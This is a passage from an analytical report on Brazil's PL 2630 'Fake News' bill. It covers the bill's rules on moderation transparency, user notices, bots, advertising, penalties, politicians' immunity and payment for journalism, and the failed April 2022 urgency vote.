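Supporters of disclosure had answered part of this at the hearings. José Renato Laranjeira, of the internet-policy laboratory LAPIN, said automated processing can produce wrong decisions, so companies should say what kind of moderation they used, justify it, and keep people involved. He wanted the amount of detail to depend on the audience. Ramênia Vieira, of the media-rights group Intervozes, said users should know when and how an algorithm affects what they can express. Maranhão wanted disclosure to cover the moderation process as well as its results.

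ITS Rio's objection is strong against publishing the exact signals that trigger a filter, because a spammer who learned that a filter catches the eleventh identical message in an hour would send ten. The objection is much weaker against publishing a half-yearly detection rate or a general account of where the training examples came from. The December text also explicitly protected security where it asked for operating criteria. Dropping the training-data duty therefore gave up useful information for a fairly small gain in security.

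### What happens to a removed post

Article 15 would have allowed a social network to remove a post first and explain afterwards. The company would have had to tell the user which post it had acted on, what it had done, whether the removal applied only in Brazil, and which clause of its rules or which law it had relied on. Migalhas, in an otherwise critical commentary on the March text, praised the duty to publish those rules in Portuguese.

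The notice would have to explain how the user could request a review and by when. If software alone made the decision, the company would have to say so and give clear information about the criteria and procedures used. ITS Rio considered this worse than the reports because swindlers and pirates would also receive explanations when the company removed their posts. But article 15 takes this duty from the LGPD, which already lets people request such information about automated decisions based on their personal data, subject to trade secret protection. Silva's text would require companies to provide it without being asked.

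The nurse can then use a prominent channel, open for at least six months, to read the explanation and request a review. The company must give reasons for its answer. If it finds a mistake, it must restore the post immediately and publicise the restoration. If the mistake also harmed fundamental rights, it must inform as many users of its error as the post originally reached, here about 40,000. A court can order it to do so.

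The same procedure applies if the company labels the post or reduces its reach, which a user might otherwise never discover. It does not apply to search engines, so the owner of a website that disappears from search results gets no notice under this article.

The procedure has two gaps. The code of conduct must set reasonable deadlines for the complaints and review channel, but the article does not mention deadlines for the company's answer. It also does not require a person to conduct the review, so software could review a decision made by other software.

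Silva allowed no exceptions to the duty to notify, although an earlier draft had included some, which Valente had welcomed. He argued that even cases that seem clear can require interpretation, and that an exception could damage users' rights. Puppi had asked for a narrower exception, to the right of appeal, for very serious material such as child sexual abuse. Her request was stronger than Silva acknowledged, because a prompt notice might warn a suspect before the police act.

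ITS Rio described the article as a miniature code of civil procedure, but acknowledged that such rules were a global trend. Claudio Henrique Ribeiro da Silva, a law professor at the Federal University of Ouro Preto, worried that the formal procedure in the Senate's version could lend legitimacy to abusive removals. Orlando Silva's text leaves companies free to write strict rules, provided they respect Brazilian law and apply their rules fairly and consistently. The nurse could show that the company had misapplied its vaccine rule, but article 15 would not help her much if the rule itself was bad.

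### Bots, advertisements and elections

Article 6 requires platforms to ban automated accounts that are not identified as such. The ban covers accounts that software runs entirely or mainly, unless the platform supplies the software. Platforms must also try to detect accounts that are more active than a human could be.

Lailla Malaquias of Twitter told the working group that many bots are useful and that the law should ban only unlawful uses. Silva's text permits useful bots but requires them to be labelled. An unlabelled account that automatically posts flood warnings would break the rule, though its owner could easily comply by adding a label.

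The same article requires platforms to label advertisements and boosted posts prominently, and to keep the label when someone shares or forwards them. ANJ (2022), a newspaper publishers' association whose members compete with platforms for advertising, praised the March text for helping consumers distinguish between news, boosted content and advertising. Article 16 also requires social networks and messaging services to identify the account that paid, and search engines to identify the advertiser.

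Article 18 would have let users of social networks and messaging services see the advertisements and boosted posts shown to them over the previous six months, along with the criteria used to profile them. The article was still in the text on 31 March. ITS Rio objected that it would force advertisers to share their targeting strategies with competitors. A competitor could learn something from many users' histories, but each user would see only their own. Without the criteria, a user could not tell why a loan company or a political party had targeted them.

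Articles 17 and 19 would have placed heavier duties on platforms that boost election advertising. They would have had to let anyone view all of this advertising, along with the payer's taxpayer number, how long each advertisement ran, the general characteristics of the target audience and the profiling techniques used. They would also have had to publish the total that each candidate, party or coalition spent on boosting with them.

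These duties extend to any boosted post that mentions a candidate, party or coalition. Diogo Rais of the Instituto Liberdade Digital had warned against confusing a mere mention of a politician with campaign advertising, and said that search engines would struggle to tell the two apart. The wide wording is useful because a supporter can pay for a political message without the campaign's involvement. But the duty to publish total spending covers only candidates, parties and coalitions, so platforms would not have to publish the supporter's total. Hartmann wanted the archive to include advertisements outside elections too.

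The strictest rule, in article 20, requires platforms to confirm the identity of everyone who advertises or boosts posts, including with a valid document, or share liability for the damage those users cause. If a fake clinic boosted posts selling a false cure and buyers lost R$200,000, a platform that had never checked the clinic's identity could have to pay the whole amount. It would not be liable under this article if it had checked. Alexandre Gibotti had asked at the August hearing for platforms to share responsibility for boosted content as a general rule, but Silva adopted a much narrower version.

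### Who would enforce the law

CGI.br, which replaced the Senate's proposed Council, would study moderation, assess the companies' reports and set guidelines for a code of conduct. It would also approve the finished code and publish indicators of compliance, but it could not fine anyone. The adopted articles do not specify who would write the code. Silva wrote in his opinion that the code would bind members of the self-regulation body, but the articles do not include that rule.

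By March, the text would have let CGI.br ask companies directly how they moderate content and why they had removed or labelled particular posts, subject to trade secrets. ITS Rio complained that this made the committee an inspector of moderation. But the power also partly addressed the institute's own fear about bad actors, because CGI.br could examine a faulty filter without the company publishing its weaknesses.

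Article 35 would have required the companies to create a self-regulation body, which the Senate's text had made optional. Silva argued that regulated self-regulation would be weak without one. The body would run a website for complaints about posts and accounts, decide what its members should do, and review members' decisions when affected users asked. People whose complaints a platform had ignored could also go to the body, which mattered because article 15 gave complainants no right to a reasoned answer.

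However, the article sets no rules on the body's membership, funding or independence from the companies. Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio asked in November whether this model works or whether the state should use its own power. Article 35 also requires the body to work with phone companies on suspending accounts of doubtful authenticity. This seems inconsistent with Silva's decision to protect pseudonyms by removing the ban on inauthentic accounts.

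Only courts could have imposed penalties. Article 31 would have allowed a warning, a fine, a temporary suspension of the service or a ban on operating. The maximum fine stayed at the Senate's 10% of the group's revenue in Brazil in its last financial year, which would be R$300 million for a group with R$3 billion in Brazilian revenue. Adriele Britto of Assespro, a software-industry association, suggested reducing the percentage to 0.5%, which would lower that group's maximum fine to R$15 million. Courts would have had to consider the gravity of the offence, repeat violations, the company's means and the effect on the flow of information in the country. The fines would have funded media education.

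Silva included suspension as a penalty because, he said, a fine based on Brazilian revenue would not affect a company that earns nothing in Brazil. He acknowledged the public outcry when courts had blocked WhatsApp, so he required an absolute majority of a court's members, or of its special body, to suspend or ban a service. A single judge could not do so under the bill. In a special body of 25 judges, 13 would have to agree even if only 15 attended.

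The December text delays most of the platforms' duties, including those on reports, moderation and advertising, until 180 days after publication, which would also have delayed penalties for breaching them. If the law had been published in mid-April 2022, the duties would have begun in mid-October, after the first round of that year's election.

### The proposed crime

Article 36 would create an offence of organising or paying for mass messaging through tools that the platform does not supply. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew the content was false, that it caused physical harm or could compromise an election, and that it was itself punishable under criminal law. Silva's opinion describes the offence as "coordinated action", but the adopted article does not require coordination, so one person with the right software could commit it.

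Someone who forwards a false cure to relatives would not commit this crime. A businessman who pays an agency to send half a million people a false accusation against a candidate might commit it, if he knows the accusation is false and the agency uses software not supplied by the platform. The article would not apply if he bought the platform's own boosting service to spread the same accusation. The article is also limited because some damaging election lies may not be crimes in themselves. A false claim about voting hours could keep people from the polls, but before using the article, prosecutors would have to find another offence that the claim fits.

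Valente thought the wording had improved but still feared that it would endanger free expression and invite abuse. Felipe França wanted the working group to delete the offence because existing laws could deal with the problem. Alexandre de Andrade Silva, a police witness, had pointed out in September that electoral law already punished people for spreading false accusations against someone they knew to be innocent. França's point is stronger because the offence covered only content that was already criminal. It mainly added a way to prosecute those who finance and run the messaging.

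### What the text did not do

Despite the bill's popular name, the December text does not define fake news or disinformation. The word "disinformation" appears in provisions on education, studies and complaints to public bodies, but it is not among the ten terms defined in article 5. Rodrigo Fragola of Assespro had asked for a more precise definition of fake news. Without a definition, officials would have no general test in the law for telling true posts from false ones.

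No article in Silva's text orders platforms to remove false posts. EFF later recalled that Brazilian digital-rights groups had pressed for rules on the process of moderation instead of restrictions on types of content, and the text largely follows that approach. ITS Rio feared that it would protect disinformation, because article 3 lists respect for a user's "personal worldview" among the law's principles. By March the same principle covered religious as well as political preferences. The institute thought people spreading false Covid-19 treatments would use it as a defence. They might try, but the December text also lists public health among its principles, and nothing in article 3 stops a platform from applying its own rules.

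The December text changes only article 15 of the Marco Civil, on access records. It leaves in place article 19, which generally requires a court order. However, article 20 of the December text would make platforms share liability for paid content from advertisers whose identity they failed to check.

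## Why did the urgency request fail in April 2022?

The request to send PL 2630 straight to the full Chamber failed on 6 April 2022 because it needed 257 votes and got 249, with 207 deputies voting against. Silva had revised the bill in the last days of March to attract more support, but it still contained two provisions that worried even people who wanted to regulate platforms. One protected politicians' posts, and the other made platforms pay for news.

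### The revisions of late March

Silva needed votes from well outside the left. Marcelo Ramos of the centrist PSD, the Chamber's vice-president, told colleagues he had criticised Silva's first version but now found him completely open to improving it (Câmara dos Deputados, 2022). Crusoé's *Para Lira, Câmara cometerá 'erro' se não aprovar lei* (2022) reported that Lira said after the vote that Silva had been taking in proposals from many areas.

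Within days, Silva narrowed the clause that classed platforms as media companies. ITS Rio had warned about editorial liability and asked whether the broad wording of 28 March might also subject platforms to other constitutional limits on media companies, such as the requirement of Brazilian ownership. The institute thought this unlikely but said the wording left the effects uncertain.

The 31 March version treated social media as media companies only for the purposes of Brazil's ineligibility law. That law lets a party, coalition, candidate or electoral prosecutor ask the electoral courts to investigate misuse of the media in favour of a candidate or party. Silva argued that the clause would help the courts deal with online abuse, according to a Correio Braziliense news report printed beside Rothenburg's (2022) political column, *Brasília-DF*. ITS Rio had proposed much the same limit, which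 would mostly have written the electoral court's existing practice into law.

Silva also added religious preferences to the principle that protected users' political preferences and personal worldview in the December text. This gave platforms no specific new duty, but Silva may have meant it to reassure evangelical deputies who feared that platforms would remove religious posts.

### Protection for politicians' accounts

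Article 22 set rules for public-interest accounts, which belong to public bodies, elected politicians and other listed officials. Holders could not block other users or earn advertising money from these accounts. But the article also extended parliamentary immunity to social networks. Brazil's constitution already shields deputies and senators from civil and criminal liability for their opinions, words and votes.

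Article 22 also gave all public-interest accounts a fast route to court. If a platform unlawfully or abusively removed a post or suspended an account, the judge had to order it restored quickly. ITS Rio pointed out that this covered everyone from the president to municipal secretaries, in a country with 5,570 municipalities. It thought the aim was to avoid a repeat of Donald Trump's removal from the main US social networks.

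On the day of the vote, about 50 civil-society organisations asked the Chamber to remove the immunity provision. According to Conectas' *Fake news PL creates immunity for parliamentarians on the networks* (2022), they argued that the provision would in practice prevent platforms from taking down false or inappropriate posts by members of Congress. ITS Rio argued more cautiously that it would discourage companies from moderating these posts.

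ITS Rio's version is easier to defend. Immunity protects politicians from lawsuits and prosecution, not from a company deleting their posts. But suppose a shopkeeper and a municipal health secretary post the same false claim about a vaccine, and a platform removes both posts. Both can appeal to the platform or bring an ordinary lawsuit, but only the secretary can also seek a quick court order under article 22. The secretary would have to show that the removal was unlawful or abusive. The platform would still have more reason to leave the secretary's post up, even though people may be more likely to believe it.

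There is a reasonable case for the fast route. Voters have an interest in hearing from the people they elect, and a platform that wrongly suspended a candidate could do damage that a judgment after the election would not repair. But a quick remedy for wrongful removals does not require an immunity clause. The same reasoning also applies to candidates who hold no office, whom article 22 would not have helped.

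The clause extending immunity divided Silva's supporters. Henrique Fontana of the PT spoke for the bill but said he would vote against the clause. Lídice da Mata of the PSB, who had served on the working group, did not want the Chamber to protect people who used public office to create or spread false news.

It did not win over the government's side either. On 5 April Giovani Cherini, a deputy from Bolsonaro's party, the PL, complained that social networks had cut him and his allies off for questioning masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Article 22 would have given him new grounds to challenge such removals, but the next day he spoke against the urgency request.

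### Payment for journalism

Article 38 would have required social networks and search engines to pay publishers for using their journalism. It left the main questions to later regulation, including who qualified, how to calculate the payments and how to settle disputes. The executive would have written those rules, according to Congresso em Foco.

Supporters of payment argue that platforms sell advertising around reporting that other companies pay to produce. A newspaper has little power to negotiate alone, because it would lose readers if it disappeared from search results. The broadcasters' association Abratel and the newspaper publishers' association ANJ represent companies that stood to receive the money. Abratel had welcomed the idea in November.

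The roughly 50 organisations wanted article 38 removed too. They said it was vague and did not define journalistic content, and that Congress had not debated the subject in depth. ITS Rio thought payment went beyond the scope of a bill on disinformation and might benefit only a handful of large media groups. It said similar rules in Australia had shown that money might not reach local and independent journalism. The platforms also said they feared that only large outlets would gain.

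ITS Rio also worried that sites publishing false stories as news might claim payment, because the article covered any legal entity, even a one-person company. These were the sites that the bill's supporters most wanted to weaken, but a definition of journalism strict enough to exclude them would also exclude many small outlets. Silva's text left the definition to the executive, which in April 2022 meant Bolsonaro's government, so even a deputy who favoured payment in principle had good reason to hesitate.

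### The campaign outside the Chamber

Twitter, Meta and Google had published an open letter against the bill in February. They argued that making platforms compensate users for wrongly deleted posts would discourage moderation, according to Congresso em Foco's *Orlando Silva rebate críticas de plataformas ao PL das Fake News*. Silva called the companies' fears unfounded.

The companies had a point about incentives. Article 19 of the Marco Civil already gave them reasons to leave posts up, and having to compensate users for mistaken removals would add another. The size of this effect would depend on how much courts awarded and how often users claimed. But without some compensation requirement, a user whose lawful post was removed would have to rely on the company's goodwill.

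Some fact-checking organisations were also uneasy about the bill, although it was meant to help contain the falsehoods they investigate. In *Brazil’s fact-checkers air concerns over so-called ‘Fake News’ bill*, written for the journalism institute Poynter, Smalley (2022) reported their concern about the bill's possible effects. Like the platforms, they complained that the text was unclear, according to Digital Watch's *Brazil’s fact-checkers air concerns over ‘Fake News’ bill*.

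Smalley's summary shows how easy it was to overstate the bill's duties. It lists a requirement to publish a report for each removal or loss of advertising income, but Silva's text required half-yearly reports with totals and a separate notice to each affected user.

### The debate and the vote

The Chamber took up the request in a virtual session on 6 April 2022. The official summary, *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/04/2022* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2022), lists it under PL 6812 of 2017, an older bill to criminalize spreading false or incomplete information online. But Lídice da Mata made clear in her speech that the vote concerned PL 2630.

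Ricardo Barros, the government's leader in the Chamber, opposed both the request and the bill. The PL and the free-market party Novo also spoke against urgency, while PT, PSOL and PCdoB supported it. Republicanos, a conservative party with strong evangelical ties, supported the request but did not want a hasty vote on the bill's content. Two deputies from the centrist MDB, Hildo Rocha and Otoni de Paula, spoke against the request, and Kim Kataguiri of União Brasil said the text needed improvement.

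Opponents mostly argued that the bill threatened free expression. Cherini called it a gag and a strategy by the left to return to power. He asked who would decide what was true and predicted a new court to judge Bolsonaro's supporters. Bia Kicis, also of the PL, said the bill promoted censorship. Marcel van Hattem of Novo argued that truthful information would be the victim, according to Radio Pichincha's *Brazilian lawmakers reject bill on fake news*.

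Supporters talked mainly about the pandemic. Fontana said that thousands of Brazilians had died because they believed false stories about vaccines, and he accused Bolsonaro's allies of wanting to keep their disinformation network running. Erika Kokay and Jorge Solla, both of the PT, made similar speeches. They gave a good reason to act against disinformation but said less about whether Silva's rules would have prevented those deaths.

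Silva defended the bill as a law on transparency. Congresso em Foco reported that he challenged opponents to name the article that established censorship. He cited article 15, which required companies to notify users of moderation, as a safeguard against censorship by the companies. He also warned that if Congress did nothing, the courts would set the rules and deputies would have no grounds to complain about judicial activism.

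Silva's answer on state censorship was sound, since no article required platforms to remove false posts. But when Rui Falcão of the PT defended the bill, he said that networks should monitor disinformation and that it should be possible to have such posts labelled or removed, which was closer to what opponents feared than to what Silva had written.

The urgency request needed votes in favour from 257 of the Chamber's 513 members, however many deputies took part, so an absence or abstention hurt Silva as much as a vote against. An ordinary bill needs only more votes for than against, provided at least 257 deputies are present. Of the 456 deputies who voted yes or no on the request, 249 voted yes, 20 more than a majority required. The same votes would have been enough to pass the bill itself.

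The deputies rejected only the faster procedure, not the bill itself. The bill now had to go through committees before reaching the floor, which almost ruled out having the new rules in force for the October election. Radio Pichincha wrongly reported that the bill had failed and that Silva was its author. Senator Vieira had filed it.

### Why Silva fell eight votes short

The request fell eight votes short. Any of several causes could account for that gap, but government opposition probably swayed the most deputies. Congresso em Foco reported that most pro-government deputies voted against the request even though their parties had recommended voting for it. Poynter (2022) reported that Bolsonaro had manoeuvred his allies in Congress to stop the bill. Silva blamed strong pressure from the government and the technology companies.

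Some of the hostility was directed at Silva personally. In an interview in Brasil de Fato's *Brazil’s delay on internet regulation bill fuels far-right hate speech*, he recalled that Bolsonaro had often asked how a communist could be in charge of the subject. Having a Communist as rapporteur made it easier for Bolsonaro's camp to present the bill as a project of the left, though many of them might have rejected the same text from someone else.

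Fear of censorship is hard to separate from loyalty to Bolsonaro, because his supporters made the censorship argument most often. Lira said on 12 April that some deputies had used free expression as a pretext to defend the companies' interests. Some may have done so, but others could sincerely distrust a bill that its own supporters described as a way to take down posts.

Payment for journalism seems to have mattered most among deputies whom Silva could still persuade. On 19 April, Lira called the lack of agreement on it the main obstacle. He also said many deputies had become more open to the bill since the vote, and he thought the problem could be solved in the medium term. Some deputies had already raised payment during the debate on urgency, so Lira did not invent this explanation after the vote.

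On 3 May, however, Lira put more weight on the companies. Congresso em Foco's *Big techs atrapalham debate sobre PL das Fake News, avalia Lira* reported that he saw large economic interests behind the resistance. The companies had money at stake in article 38, and the transparency rules might have exposed how they distribute content. They certainly campaigned against the bill, but the government was also pressing deputies to oppose it, so it is difficult to attribute a particular number of votes to the companies. Silva and Lira also had an obvious interest in blaming them, since otherwise they would have had to admit that the text or their own vote count was at fault.

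The election made agreement harder. Cherini said he would discuss the subject only after October and claimed that the bill targeted people who used the internet to express their views. The December text delayed most of the platforms' duties by 180 days, so unless Silva had shortened that delay, they would have begun only after the first round. Both sides probably exaggerated how much the bill could have changed the campaign.

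Silva also complained about attendance. He said he had gone to the presiding table during the session to say that Lira should wait because too few deputies were present. By then the session had the minimum attendance needed to begin voting, and the list of speakers had run out.

Fifty-seven deputies did not vote either way, and Silva needed only eight of them. If they had split in the same proportion as their colleagues, about 31 would have supported him, bringing his total to 280. But turnout was not low, at 456 of 513, and the missing deputies may not have been typical. A deputy who disliked the request but did not want to oppose it publicly could stay away, with the same effect as voting no.

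Delaying the vote might therefore have saved the request. Rothenburg reported that many people thought Lira had not pushed as hard as he could for its approval. Lira's refusal to delay is consistent with that but is weak evidence for it, and he publicly supported the bill before and after the vote.

Silva told journalists that he might file a new request if he could first negotiate the text further and win more support. He thought the bill needed at least 280 votes to pass safely.

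### What happened afterwards

Lira said on 19 April that he did not expect another attempt in the following two weeks. In May he said he would schedule one only when it had a real chance of passing. The Chamber next voted on urgency on 25 April 2023, after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had replaced Bolsonaro as president, and approved it by 238 to 192. Only the PL and Novo opposed it as parties, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova urgência do PL das Fake News* (2023), whereas many of the parties in favour had been divided a year earlier.

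Yet Silva's 238 votes were 11 fewer than in 2022 and would have fallen short of the 257 required then. Correio Braziliense's *Urgência no ataque à mentira* (2023) attributed the approval mainly to Lira's use of a power in the Chamber's rules. Lira must have put the request to a vote on terms that did not require 257. His choice of procedure therefore mattered more than any growth in support, which also makes his reluctance to wait in 2022 look more important.

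The Chamber planned to vote on the bill itself on 2 May 2023, but postponed the vote at Silva's request. Congresso em Foco reported that deputies had filed many new amendments and that Silva hoped to win more votes by accepting some from parties such as Podemos and Solidariedade. A defeat on the floor would have shelved the bill for good. The PL and the PSOL-Rede alliance opposed the delay.

In April 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, attacked the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes over orders to block accounts. Three days later Lira and the Chamber's leadership removed Silva as rapporteur. They shelved PL 2630, and Lira announced a new working group to draft a different proposal. Silva objected that nobody could restart the debate from zero, because the same disputes would return.
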